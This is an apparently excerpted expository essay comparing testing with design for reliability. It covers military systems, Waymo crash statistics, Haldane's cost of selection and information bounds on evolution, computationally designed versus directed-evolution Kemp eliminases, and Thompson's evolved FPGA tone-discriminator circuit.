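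Systems that seldom have to act are much easier to test. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could expect a failure within about 16 days at the same level of reliability. This approach might suit some emergency systems, but a flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs every second, and testers can do little to speed up its tests.

Engineers can sometimes choose a structure that makes a strong reliability claim easier to support. At Sizewell B, a much simpler hard-wired system backs up the 100,000 lines of software and can also shut the reactor down. Suppose tests support a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 for software like this, and engineers put the chance that the simple backup contains any flaw at 1 in 100. Littlewood argues that they could then claim a 1 in a million probability that both systems fail together, provided that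 a flaw in the backup doesn't make the software more likely to fail. Testers would need millions of trials without a failure to show this directly.

A system may still be far more reliable than anyone can show before it enters service, as the later records of some airliners suggest.

### Discarding variants instead of repairing them

The rule of three also limits selection. Suppose a maker has 1,000 designs, half of which fail in 1% of trials and half in 0.1%. She cannot tell the two kinds apart by looking, so she tests each design 100 times and keeps those that never fail.

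A design from the worse half survives with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so about 183 of the 500 remain. In the better half, the chance is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, so about 452 remain. After 100,000 trials, the maker has about 635 survivors with a mean failure rate of 0.36%, down from 0.55% at the start. If she picks a survivor at random, it still has a 29% chance of coming from the worse half. Her test was too short to separate the two groups, because 100 trials without a failure only show that a design's failure rate is below about 3%, and every design met that standard from the beginning.

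With 500 trials per design, nearly all of the worse half would fail, and the survivors' mean failure rate would drop to 0.11%. This would take up to half a million trials. Further testing could hardly lower the rate, since even the best designs in the collection fail 0.1% of the time, and the maker would need new variants to get below that.

Suppose the worse 500 designs all share one fault that causes their extra failures. An engineer who tests designs at random and examines each failure will find this fault after about 220 trials on average. If she understands it and can remove it from the whole family, the mean failure rate falls to 0.1% at once. These assumptions are generous, since the designs may have 500 different faults or she may misread the cause. Still, a diagnosis can be worth much more than a pass-or-fail result.

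### American weapons programmes

The National Research Council panel concluded that "testing reliability in" is "both inefficient and ineffective" compared with designing for reliability from the start. Engineers who discover a failure mode late may have to change the structure of the whole system, which delays it and raises its cost. Late changes also tend to cause problems between parts, because nobody has worked out all their effects.

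According to the panel, the Department of Defense emphasised reliability in design and manufacturing from 1980 until the mid-1990s, then let contractors rely mainly on tests towards the end of development. In 2011 the department's test office criticised an industry method in which about 30% of a system's reliability comes from the design and 70% from repairs during testing.

Putting reliability off can be expensive. After seven years of producing the F-22 fighter, the Air Force needed an extra $400 million to deal with quality problems and help the aircraft meet its basic reliability requirement. A former head of the test office estimated that raising the mean time to failure of one type of Seahawk helicopter by 2.4 hours would have saved $592 million over 20 years.

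Many systems miss their targets, but the counts vary with the period and with what the analysts counted. Most of the counts below come from the National Research Council. The last comes from *Reliability Survey of Military Acquisition Systems*, by Bell, Avery and Wells, who work for a research institute that advises the Pentagon.

| Period | What the analysts counted | Share that met the reliability requirement |
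|---|---|---|
| 1985–1990 | Operational tests of major systems | 41% |
| 1996–2000 | Operational tests of major systems | 20% |
| 1997–2006 | Operational tests of major Army systems | about a third |
| 2006–2011 | 52 systems reported to Congress | 50% |
| 1997–2013 | Systems that had an operational test | 56% |

None of the 52 systems in the fourth row lost its funding, so contractors had little to fear from missing a target.

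The first two rows seem to support the panel best, because the share of successful tests halved at about the time the department stopped emphasising design. However, in the same years the department also abolished sets of military standards, cut staff severely and gave up much of its central oversight of quality and testing. The National Research Council also mentions that an advisory board to the Pentagon found the department had stopped using reliability growth in development more than 15 years earlier. If so, many of these systems had neither careful design nor a proper programme of testing and repair, and their failures are weak evidence about which works better.

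The National Research Council panel also knew of reliability requirements that were technically impossible to meet and others that no test could check. A system that misses an impossible target may still be well designed. In 2007 the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, blamed poorly defined requirements, contracts that ignored reliability and poor tracking of reliability growth.

Bell and colleagues offer more direct evidence, although it is thin. In their 2013 survey, 13 of the 15 programmes that had set and met reliability criteria for entering the final operational tests went on to reach their reliability targets. None of the seven programmes that had not met such criteria reached its target. The difference is too large to be chance, and it fits the panel's claim that most final shortfalls go back to poor reliability in the earliest tests. More testing seems rarely to fix a system that is unreliable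 when it enters the final tests.

The paper recommends designing for reliability, which may be good advice, but its survey did not compare design with testing. The questions the paper lists are about growth plans, targets and test results. None of the six growth policies it examined made a measurable difference to success. Programmes with a reliability growth curve did slightly worse than those without, at 58% against 64%, and some respondents said that programmes had drawn the curve afterwards because the test office asked for it.

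The panel also compares the department with commercial manufacturers, which it says have commonly succeeded by designing for high reliability early on. But commercial firms also pay for warranty claims and lose customers when their products break, whereas the government carries most of the risk of an unreliable weapon. Better incentives could therefore explain some of the firms' success. A fair test would need similar programmes with similar budgets, some of which spent more on design and others more on early testing, and the panel had no such comparison. Its reasons for distrusting late repairs are convincing. The defence figures show that the department's approach often failed, but not how much testing contributed to the failures.

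### Driverless cars

Large-scale exposure has worked much better for driverless cars. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the American research institute RAND calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they were safe. The death rate for American drivers was then about 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover the shorter distance and 400 years to cover the longer one.

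Kalra and Paddock considered test fleets, but paying passengers have since made a far larger fleet possible. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven about 271 million miles in five American metropolitan areas with nobody at the wheel. Waymo says they now cover more than 4 million miles a week, so they must have passed 275 million soon afterwards. At that pace, reaching 8.8 billion miles would take about 40 more years, or less if the fleet keeps growing.

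Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to give separate figures for fatal crashes. At the average American rate, human drivers would have been involved in only about three deaths over those 271 million miles. The required 275 million miles must also be free of deaths, and a single death raises the requirement to about 435 million.

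Less serious crashes are more frequent, so the evidence about them is much stronger. Waymo calculates that its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance. That is an 82% reduction, which implies about 185 crashes instead of over 1,000. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the reduction is 95%, or roughly 3 crashes instead of 58.

Waymo produced these figures itself, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, reached a similar result. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* describes the institute's study of about 50 million driverless miles in four cities. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The results varied from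 76% fewer reportable crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

Both comparisons depend on judgements about human drivers, who leave many small crashes unreported. The institute's researchers judged which of 736 reported crashes of automated vehicles an ordinary driver would have reported to the police, and kept only 22%. Waymo raises the human injury-crash figures by 32% to allow for unreported crashes. Without this adjustment, its cars would still show a reduction of about 76%, so the adjustment cannot account for the result.

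Critics object that Waymo compares its cars with a human average that includes old cars and distracted drivers, so part of the difference may come from new vehicles with automatic emergency braking. Phil Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) that overall safety figures can serve as publicity and draw attention away from unusual situations, traffic jams and minor incidents. A robotaxi that blocks a street has failed at part of its job even if nobody is hurt.

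Waymo has also changed its software many times over those 271 million miles. Under the cautious policy for repaired programs, the mileage count restarts at zero with each new version. A version used for three months drives about 50 million miles. Human drivers would have around 190 crashes with injuries over that distance, so Waymo would notice fairly quickly if a new version had them as often. It could not learn much about deaths in that time, because human drivers would be involved in about one per 100 million miles.

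It is also unclear how much of the cars' safety came from large-scale exposure. Waymo reported 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians after 56.7 million miles and 93% fewer after 271 million. For motorcyclists, the reduction was 82% both times. The totals overlap, and the company entered new areas in between, which may have hidden some improvement. But the cars seem to have been about as safe relative to human drivers early on as they are now, so the later miles may have mainly confirmed that they were reliable.

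Self-driving cars also have a far lower standard to meet than aviation software. At 25 miles an hour, human driving results in about 3 deaths per 10 million hours, nearly 3,000 times the failure rate that Butler and Finelli considered. Waymo's trials are also cheap because passengers pay for many of the miles. If the cars do crash less than the drivers they replace, each additional mile prevents some harm on average. Nobody could be sure of that at the start, and Waymo spent years testing with people ready to take the wheel before it let the cars drive alone.

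## What natural selection costs in time and trials

A test engineer can examine a broken part and remove the cause of the failure from every later copy. Natural selection involves no such diagnosis. Each trial is an organism's life, and the only result is how many offspring it leaves. Biologists have worked out how many generations and deaths an improvement takes under these conditions, and which faults are too rare for selection to remove.

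### Most improvements disappear

Suppose one bacterium in a large, stable population has a mutation that gives it a 1% advantage, so it leaves an average of 1.01 surviving offspring while the others leave 1. If the number of offspring varies randomly around the average (a Poisson distribution), it still has about a 36% chance of leaving none, and each of its offspring faces nearly the same risk.

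Let s be the advantage and π the chance that the mutation survives in the long run. It disappears only if the line of every offspring dies out, which gives

1 − π = e^(−(1+s)π)

A new mutation with a small advantage s has a probability π ≈ 2s of spreading through the population. A mutation with a 1% advantage therefore has about a 2% chance, so on average it has to arise 50 times before one copy spreads. In a population of a million, that copy then takes about 2,000 generations to replace the alternatives, whereas an engineer who measures a 1% improvement can put it in the next model.

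### Haldane's cost of selection

In 1957 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane calculated how many deaths it takes to replace one gene with a better one. *Substitution load revisited* (Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel, 2025) sets out his reasoning and tests part of it. Haldane counted "selective deaths", the extra deaths among individuals that lack the better gene. He also counted offspring that are never born. If a share p of a population of N has the gene, and lacking it lowers fitness by a fraction s, there are s(1 − p)N selective deaths in a generation.

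The total number of selective deaths hardly depends on the strength of selection, s, because stronger selection kills more individuals per generation but finishes sooner. The share p grows by about sp(1 − p) per generation, so the total per member of the population is the integral of 1/p from the starting share p₀ to 1, which is ln(1/p₀). For a gene that starts in one individual in 10,000, this is 9.2 deaths per member in a species with one copy of each gene, and 18.4 in a typical case with two copies. Haldane used 30 to allow for harder cases, so a population of 10,000 would need 300,000 selective deaths to replace one gene.

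Haldane estimated that replacing one gene variant with another takes selective deaths totaling about 30 times the population. He guessed that a species could sustain selective deaths of only about 10% of its population per generation, so each replacement would take about 300 generations. At that rate, two species that differ at 1,000 genes would need 300,000 generations to diverge. Proteins later turned out to change faster than this, and in 1968 Motoo Kimura argued that most of the changes must be neutral and spread by chance.

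Critics attacked different steps of the calculation:

- Haldane compared the average individual with an ideal one that has every improved gene, but such an individual probably doesn't exist. Warren Ewens compared the average with the best individual likely to be alive and got about 20 generations per gene, for genes with a 1% advantage.
- John Maynard Smith pointed out that one death can count towards many replacements at once, for instance if the worst half of the population dies in each generation. His model assumed that the survivors could always produce enough young to make up the loss.
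- Masatoshi Nei and Joseph Felsenstein separately rebuilt the limit without the ideal individual. If each adult has k young for selection to act on, replacements must be at least ln(1/p₀)/ln(k) generations apart. Haldane's 10% corresponds to k = 1.1, which gives 97 generations. With k = 2 it would be 13.

The 10% was a guess, and Matheson and colleagues checked it against records of 517 genotypes of thale cress, a small weed, grown in eight combinations of place, water and crowding. Selective deaths made up at least 8.5% of all deaths, and as many as 95% in dry, crowded pots in Madrid. Thale cress makes many seeds and these plants grew in experimental plots, so the figures may be much lower for wild mammals. Matheson and colleagues also show that no single formula gives the limit when selection acts at several stages of life.

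The figure of 300 generations per gene is therefore not a law, but selection still requires deaths. The zoologist Darlington thought that Haldane had overestimated how many, but that the number was still high enough to keep most species from ever being fully adapted. In his view, they are usually "just a little better than their competitors for the time being".

### Faults too rare to select against

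Chance limits how small a fault selection can remove. In a population of N animals, each with two copies of every gene, a new mutation starts as one copy in 2N. If it makes no difference to survival, its chance of eventually replacing all other versions of the gene is 1/(2N). A harmful mutation has a lower chance, but in a small population the difference can be tiny.

Biologists call these random changes genetic drift. They measure its strength by the effective population size, Nₑ, which is the size of an idealised population in which chance would matter as much as it does in the real one. Nₑ is usually far smaller than the actual population. A common estimate for humans is about 10,000. As a rule of thumb, selection has little effect on advantages or disadvantages smaller than 1/(2Nₑ).

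Suppose a genetic fault makes an organ fail and kills one in a million carriers before they can breed. The rule puts the dividing line at an Nₑ of 500,000. The table uses Kimura's formula for the spread of a mutation and assumes that each copy of the faulty gene adds one in a million to the risk of death.

| Effective population size | Chance that the fault spreads to everyone, compared with a harmless mutation |
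|---|---|
| 10,000 | 98% |
| 100,000 | 81% |
| 500,000 | 31% |
| 5,000,000 | 4 in 100 million |

In a species like ours, selection would hardly act against this fault. A rare failure takes a great many trials to appear, and the rule of three in testing rests on a similar reason. An engineer who finds the same fault on a drawing can remove it even if the product sells only ten copies.

Selection can still act on a mechanism that protects against many rare faults at once. If 1,000 different faults each kill one animal in a million, a repair mechanism that prevents them all increases survival by about one in 1,000, which is 20 times the threshold for an Nₑ of 10,000. Evolved organisms should therefore be better protected by general defences, such as DNA repair and spare capacity, than by precise fixes for particular rare faults.

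### Yudkowsky's speed limit

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, argued in a 2007 series of blog posts that evolution designs slowly and without foresight. Even a mutation with a 3% advantage has only a 6% chance of spreading through a population, and spreading takes hundreds of generations. A mutation also has to be useful immediately. Except by rare luck, a population can't go through a worse form to reach a better one, or make two changes together when neither helps alone, both of which human engineers do routinely.

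This case mostly stands, but Yudkowsky also tried to derive a firm limit in *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. If two parents have 16 children and the population is stable, all but two of the children must die or fail to breed. He called this three bits of selection, because each bit eliminates half the possibilities and an eighth remain. He estimated that mammals get roughly one bit per generation for the whole gene pool. Copying errors damage each letter of DNA about once in 100 million generations, so he concluded that one bit of selection per generation could protect only about 100 million letters, or 25 megabytes.

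The derivation was wrong. According to a summary on LessWrong, the forum that now hosts the post, computer simulations failed to support it. Goetz, another contributor, showed that dividing n organisms into a fitter half and a less fit half provides n bits, not the one bit per generation that the derivation assumed. If the organisms compete in pairs instead, the n/2 contests provide n/2 bits.

The physicist David MacKay showed in 1999 that the rate at which selection can add information to a genome depends on sex. In his model, fitness is the number of correct sites in a genome of G sites, and the fitter half of the offspring survive. Without recombination, the offspring differ only by new mutations, and the population gains at most about one bit per generation. Recombination shuffles the parents' genes, so the offspring differ by roughly √G correct sites, and keeping the fitter half can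 gain a similar number. For 100 million sites, this could be a few thousand bits per generation. MacKay assumed that each site contributes to fitness independently. Yudkowsky wrote a program to test this, and it did not show the √G growth, though he said he did not fully understand the program's behaviour.

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general bound. They measure information by how far selection shifts the probable outcomes of evolution away from those of chance alone, so fixing one particular letter of DNA out of four counts as two bits. The bound is

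information gained per generation ≤ k × N × C

where C measures how unequally individuals reproduce because of their genes. The factor k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents.

Earlier limits were stricter by a factor of about N, the population size. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) recounts, for example, Kimura's point that Haldane's cost of selection equals the information gained by fixing a gene. Hledík and colleagues explain that this cost applies to strong selection. If only carriers of a gene can breed, the gene takes over in one generation, but most of the cost goes into making the takeover fast. Weak selection slightly changes the odds of the final outcome and can gain up to N bits for the same cost.

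Hledík and colleagues also simulated 40 individuals with 1,000 genes, each with a better and a worse version. Selection was weak enough that an average gene held less than a tenth of a bit, so the better version was present only about two thirds of the time. Together, the genes held 88 bits of information about the trait under selection, and this required very little selection. In principle, the bound would allow humans to gain 600 bits per generation, enough to specify a tenth of the genome in a million generations. They think this is unlikely to have happened, since some selection was probably strong and some reversed earlier gains.

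### Forty traits

How long it takes to find something that works depends on whether partial success gives an advantage, so the bounds alone don't determine it. Suppose a machine has 40 yes-or-no traits and works perfectly only if all of them are right. If getting only some of them right gives no advantage, a random trial succeeds with probability 1 in 2⁴⁰, so success takes about 10¹² trials on average.

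Now suppose that each correct trait improves the machine a little. Someone can change one randomly chosen trait at a time and keep the change if the machine gets better. Starting with all 40 wrong, the first change always helps, the next helps 39 times in 40, and the last wrong trait takes 40 trials on average to find. The total is

40 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/40) ≈ 171

The gap between 10¹² and 171 trials comes entirely from partial credit. In an intermediate case, where traits provide a benefit only in complete groups of ten, a random search through one group at a time takes about 1,000 trials per group, or 4,000 in all.

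Recording which traits have been tried helps much less than partial credit. Trying each trait once in turn takes 40 trials instead of 171. Living populations need considerably more than 171 because, unlike this search, they don't keep every improvement. If each correct trait raises fitness by 1%, about 49 out of 50 helpful mutations disappear.

### When selection is fast and when it is slow

In real organisms, a gene's effect on fitness often depends on other genes, which biologists call epistasis. They picture fitness as height on a landscape where neighbouring points differ by one mutation. A population climbs until it reaches a local peak, where any one mutation would lower fitness.

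*How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) describes two extreme cases for a bacterium with 5 million letters of DNA, starting from a random sequence. If the letters don't interact, selection eventually finds the best possible genome, changing about three quarters of the letters. If every letter affects the value of every other, the population reaches a local peak after only about 17 changes. Selection then acts against any change to any letter, so the whole genome looks finely tuned even though almost all of it is still the original random sequence. An evolved system can therefore be far from the best one available even when every small change would make it worse.

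Evolution may take too long to reach even a local fitness peak. Artem Kaznatcheev, in *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (2019), distinguishes easy landscapes, where a population reaches a peak in a moderate number of steps, from hard ones, where this takes infeasibly long. He constructs hard landscapes with a single peak and an uphill path to it from everywhere. The population keeps improving, but its route can be exponentially long. This assumes that mutations are rare and spread one at a time. On more rugged landscapes, where two changes can be harmful separately but helpful together, he argues that no evolutionary process can reliably find a local peak quickly, provided a standard but unproven conjecture in computer science is true. These are worst cases, and nobody knows how common they are in nature.

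Krishnendu Chatterjee and colleagues studied a different obstacle in 2014. A random DNA sequence matches any target sequence at about a quarter of its positions. If selection begins to help only when, say, half the positions match, a population must first reach that point by chance, and the expected time grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. Having many separate targets does not necessarily shorten the search. If some process, such as gene duplication, keeps supplying new starting sequences a few steps from the target, the time grows only as a power of the length, and the search becomes feasible.

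The computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked in 2009 which behaviours could evolve with realistic resources. In his model, an organism has a rule for responding to its surroundings, and selection depends only on the rule's score, which is how often it gives the best response. Population size, generations and experiences per lifetime can grow no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. If all combinations of conditions are equally common, a rule such as "flower when it is warm, wet and light" can evolve, because leaving out a condition or adding a wrong one changes the score in a way that selection can act on.

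A rule such as "respond when an odd number of these conditions hold" cannot evolve in Valiant's model. A version that uses the wrong set of conditions is right exactly half the time, however close that set is to the correct one, so its score doesn't show which changes would bring it closer. A person who can examine individual cases can find the correct set with simple algebra, because each case gives one equation. For 40 conditions, slightly more than 40 error-free cases are usually enough. If she had only an overall score for each rule, she might have to try a large share of the 10¹² possible sets.

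### What evolution does well without a model

Selection works even when nobody understands the system, and it runs an enormous number of trials at once. A flask can hold 10 billion bacteria, and roughly one division in a thousand produces a mutation, so each generation brings about 10 million new mutations. A bacterium with 5 million letters of DNA has only 15 million possible single-letter changes, so most of them occur within a few generations. But there are about 10¹⁴ possible pairs of changes, so parallel trials help much less when two changes are useful only together.

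Some evolved structures also cope well with failure. Whitacre, Rohlfshagen and colleagues (2011), in *Evolutionary Mechanics*, point to parts whose functions partly overlap, which biologists call degeneracy. Unlike identical spares, these parts have different weaknesses, so one disturbance is less likely to disable them all. They can also do other jobs when they aren't needed as spares, which makes the extra capacity less wasteful.

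Whitacre and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated fleet of vehicles with uncertain future tasks. Fleets with partly overlapping vehicle types handled unexpected changes much better than conventionally divided ones without losing efficiency, but they were harder to plan centrally. The researchers chose the simulation's conditions to suit the idea, but the results do suggest that engineers can copy a useful feature of evolved systems without evolving their designs.

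Evolved systems can also be modular, with parts that have many internal connections and few external ones, so that one part can change without disrupting the rest. In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved simulated logic circuits and found that a fixed goal usually produced non-modular ones. When they switched every 20 generations between goals that shared sub-problems, modular circuits appeared. Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson later evolved modular networks by penalizing connections. Abbott gives a more general reason to expect adaptable structures in nature: over long periods, lineages that are hard to modify die out. Engineers often start a new version from scratch, so their products do not have to be easy to modify.

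### No target set in advance

Natural selection can end at any of a huge number of successful forms, but an engineer's customer wants a particular one. This difference makes evolution's record look less like evidence for selection as an engineering method. In *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms*, a paper on programs that breed solutions to problems, Toffoli (2000) points out that evolution was not bound to produce a fast animal. Cheetahs became fast, but their ancestors might have prospered through stealth or a different metabolism, and people would then admire that instead.

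Toffoli imagines evolving a camera in a computer. The program needs a score that rewards useful intermediate steps, or it has the same problem as a search for all 40 traits at once. But a camera without a shutter, or with a leaky box, takes no usable pictures. To reward progress on each part in the right order, the programmer has to know roughly what a camera looks like and how to build one, and then she might as well design it. Toffoli accepts that a single part, such as a lens, can evolve quickly with a simple score.

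Toffoli also argues that evolution seldom runs at full speed. Most species change little over millions of years. If the environment changes back and forth, the net change grows only with the square root of time. He thinks most major change comes from arms races, in which organisms keep raising the standard for one another. When some trees grow taller, their neighbours have to grow taller to reach the light, and the challenge never far exceeds what the trees can manage. Hillis set up a small arms race like this between his sorting networks and their tests.

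Toffoli gives an argument without measurements, and it does not show that selection fails whenever people set the target. Chemists who use directed evolution choose the property they want before they start. They usually begin with an enzyme that already has a little of it, so the test can detect small improvements from the first round.

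## Designed and evolved proteins, circuits and programs compared

Chemists, electronic engineers and programmers have tried both design and selection on problems whose solutions are much easier to measure than to invent, although Toffoli doubted that anyone could evolve a camera without already knowing how to build one. In several cases they recorded how many variants they tested and how the products behaved under other conditions.

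### Two ways to make an enzyme

An enzyme is a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction. It is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard types. Their order determines how the chain folds and what the enzyme can do. Frances Arnold, a chemical engineer who shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, developed directed evolution to improve enzymes without predicting which changes would help.

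In each round of directed evolution, a chemist copies an enzyme's gene by a method that makes occasional mistakes. She puts the copies into bacteria, so that each colony produces one variant, and measures how well each variant carries out the desired reaction. She starts the next round from the best one. An enzyme of 250 amino acids has 4,750 possible single changes, so a chemist who screens a few thousand variants will see many of them. She will miss nearly all of the more than 11 million possible pairs of changes, so directed evolution, like natural selection, works best when single changes help on their own.

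David Baker, a biochemist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, led much of the work on computational enzyme design. Designers start with the reaction they want the enzyme to speed up. During a reaction, the atoms pass through a short-lived, high-energy arrangement called the transition state, which an enzyme makes easier to reach. Designers calculate where a few amino acids should sit around the transition state, then search known protein shapes for one that can hold them there. A program chooses the remaining amino acids by minimising the protein's estimated energy, and researchers make and test the most promising designs.

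Small errors in the calculated energy barrier cause large errors in the predicted reaction rate. The rate is proportional to e^(−ΔG/RT), where ΔG is the height of the barrier, R is the gas constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature, an error of 1.4 kilocalories per mole, about the energy of a weak hydrogen bond, changes the predicted rate tenfold.

### Kemp eliminases

Chemists often compare methods on the Kemp elimination, in which a base removes a hydrogen ion from a small ring-shaped molecule and the ring opens. No natural enzyme is known to have evolved for this reaction, and chemists can measure its rate by a change in light absorption. The reaction needs little more than a well-placed base, but according to *Enzyme Enhancement Through Computational Stability Design Targeting NMR-Determined Catalytic Hotspots*, it is hard to speed up greatly because the transition state is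 so similar to the starting molecule that an enzyme can hardly favour one over the other.

In 2008 Baker and colleagues published the first designed Kemp eliminases. *Recent advances in rational approaches for enzyme engineering* recounts that only eight of the 59 designs worked, and those eight were weak. Chemists then improved several of them by directed evolution. The table gives each enzyme's efficiency, which measures how fast it works when the starting molecule is scarce, in M⁻¹ s⁻¹ (litres per mole per second). A typical natural enzyme has an efficiency of about 100,000.

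| Enzyme | What chemists did to it | Efficiency before | Efficiency after |
|---|---|---|---|
| KE07 | Directed evolution | 12 | 2,600 |
| KE59 | Stabilising changes and 16 rounds of directed evolution | 163 | 600,000 |
| HG3 | 17 rounds of directed evolution | 430 | 230,000 |
| Des27 | Computed changes, 12 variants tested | 130 | 12,700 |
| Des27.7, the best of those 12 | One more computed change | 12,700 | 123,000 |

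The designed enzyme HG3 was a revision of HG-1, which was inactive. The designers changed the shape and flexibility of the pocket where the reaction takes place and how much water could enter it, as *Electrostatics as a Guiding Principle in Understanding and Designing Enzymes* describes. HG3 converted less than one molecule per second, and directed evolution raised the rate to 700 per second.

*Use of an Improved Matching Algorithm to Select Scaffolds for Enzyme Design* reports that the evolved enzyme's pocket resembles the ideal one the designers were aiming for. The evolved enzyme's crystal structure helped researchers see what was wrong with the original, which held the transition state loosely and had unstable hydrogen bonds. The designers had the right idea but could not place the atoms accurately enough.

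In *Complete computational design of high-efficiency Kemp elimination enzymes*, Listov, Vos and colleagues (2025) tried to design efficient enzymes without directed evolution. They combined fragments of related natural proteins into thousands of new backbones, computed millions of designs and chose 73 to test. Three worked, but about as poorly as earlier designs. The team then computed 18 altered versions of the best two. Of the 12 versions of one of these, Des27, eight were better than the original and four were worse. The best was nearly 100 times as efficient as the original.

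The last improvement came from replacing a single amino acid. For about two decades, designers had assumed that a ring-shaped amino acid had to hold the molecule in place, and Listov and colleagues had forced one into every design. When they replaced it with leucine, which has no ring, the efficiency rose tenfold to 123,000. A single round of directed evolution would probably have tried this replacement, because it takes only one changed letter of DNA and random mutation doesn't depend on a theory of how the enzyme works.

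### Which route did better

Design needed far fewer laboratory tests than directed evolution, but directed evolution still produced the best enzymes. Listov and colleagues tested about 93 proteins to find their best enzyme. If each round of directed evolution screened 1,000 variants, the 17 rounds on HG3 took 17,000 tests. The evolved HG3 is almost twice as efficient as Listov's 2025 design and over 20 times as fast when the starting molecule is plentiful. The evolved KE59 is about five times as efficient as the 2025 design.

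The 2025 work also involved some selection. The team could not predict which three of the 73 designs would work, and it computed further changes only for designs that did. The designs' backbones also came from natural proteins. Listov and colleagues claim only that they did not need to screen large collections of mutants, and their results support that.

It is less clear how often the method would produce an enzyme this good. In another series, Listov and colleagues started from natural backbones instead of assembled ones. Twenty of 55 designs worked, but none had an efficiency above 155, and two further stages of refinement raised the best to about 2,000. The team suggests that the assembled backbones did better because they were more varied, but with only one outstanding enzyme, luck could also explain the result.

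No study has compared design and evolution using two teams with the same budget and starting date. The 2025 designers had better software and 17 years of published work on this reaction, including the structures of evolved enzymes. The reaction also suits directed evolution unusually well because the test is quick. Listov and colleagues point out that chemists can only evolve enzymes for reactions they can measure in large numbers. If each measurement took a day, a team could still run 93 tests but not 17,000.

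Designed and evolved enzymes also differ in stability. The best of the 12 Des27 variants stayed folded up to about 86 °C because the designers had worked on the stability of the whole protein. Evolving an enzyme for activity often makes it less stable, and KE59 was so unstable to begin with that chemists had to strengthen it by adding amino acids common in related proteins. Selection for one task does not always make an enzyme more specialized, since the evolved KE59 accepted a wider range of starting molecules than the original.

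### A circuit that worked on one chip

Electronic engineers have evolved circuits on real chips, where the physics is even harder to calculate. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic cells can be rewired by loading a string of bits. The circuit had to give a steady high voltage for one of two tones, 1 kHz and 10 kHz, and a steady low voltage for the other. He allowed it 100 cells and no clock. A signal passes through a cell in a few nanoseconds, while the tones' periods are about 100,000 times longer, and many people thought the task impossible.

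Thompson began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. A computer loaded each string into the chip, played ten half-second bursts of the two tones, and scored the circuit by the difference between its average output voltages for the two. It bred the next 50 strings mainly from the better circuits, with a few mutations in each. After 5,000 generations, or about 250,000 tests, the best circuit's output seemed perfect on an oscilloscope. The run took two to three weeks and needed no human attention.

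Thompson had first tried a score that only registered whether the output was high or low, but it failed because small improvements didn't raise the score. He also had to adjust the later score so that circuits that merely copied the input earned nothing, because the population would otherwise have got stuck on them.

Only 32 cells mattered to the final circuit. Some had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson fixed them at a constant value. He suggests that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

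The circuit worked perfectly across the 10 °C range in which the population had evolved. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, the output began to flicker. When he loaded the same circuit into another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. It also did worse on another chip of the same model.

Thompson scored his circuits on one small piece of silicon. The exact delays in its cells and the interference between them were much the same in every test, so circuits that relied on these effects scored as well as circuits that did not. Conventional designers avoid such effects by using the cells only as on-off switches and usually waiting for a clock tick so that every signal has time to settle. Thompson explains that designers have to restrict how the parts interact because nobody could solve the equations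 for all the interactions at once. These restrictions leave much of what the silicon can do unused, but they also make the design portable, because small differences between chips no longer matter.

Circuits that people design have the same problem when they rely on uncontrolled timing. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, built a simple oscillator by hand and loaded it into four chips of the same model. Its frequency ranged from 9.37 to 9.91 million cycles per second, a spread of about 6%.

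Short tests miss other faults. Whitley and colleagues evolved a pulse generator by counting its pulses for one second, and the winning circuit hit the target. But its pulses came at irregular intervals, and later counts missed the target by as much as 100 pulses per second. Thompson tested each of his circuits for five seconds at a time. A fault that occurred once an hour would appear in only about one such test in 720, so selection would hardly act against it.

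### Testing on several chips at once

After Thompson moved his circuits to the new part of the chip, another 100 generations restored perfect performance. When he moved the population back, the new best circuit did worse in the old location, although another circuit in the population still worked perfectly there. Selection in the new location had partly replaced the circuits' dependence on the old location with dependence on the new one.

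Thompson therefore planned to test every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, and to score it on all of them together. A circuit that relies on a peculiarity of one chip would then fail on most of the others. The chips can run at the same time, so the extra tests need more equipment but no more time. He later built an apparatus for this, called the Evolvatron. Thompson and Layzell continued the work in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000). Thompson warned that success was not certain, because no set of chips covers every combination of conditions.

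Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory tried repeating the selection when conditions changed. Keymeulen, Zebulum and colleagues (2004), in *High Temperature Experiments for Circuit Self-Recovery*, heated a reconfigurable chip until its circuits stopped working properly, then evolved new ones in place. They recovered working circuits at up to 280 °C. This could be valuable on a spacecraft that nobody can repair, but the spacecraft has to operate without the circuit while the new one evolves, and it needs a reliable way to score the candidates.

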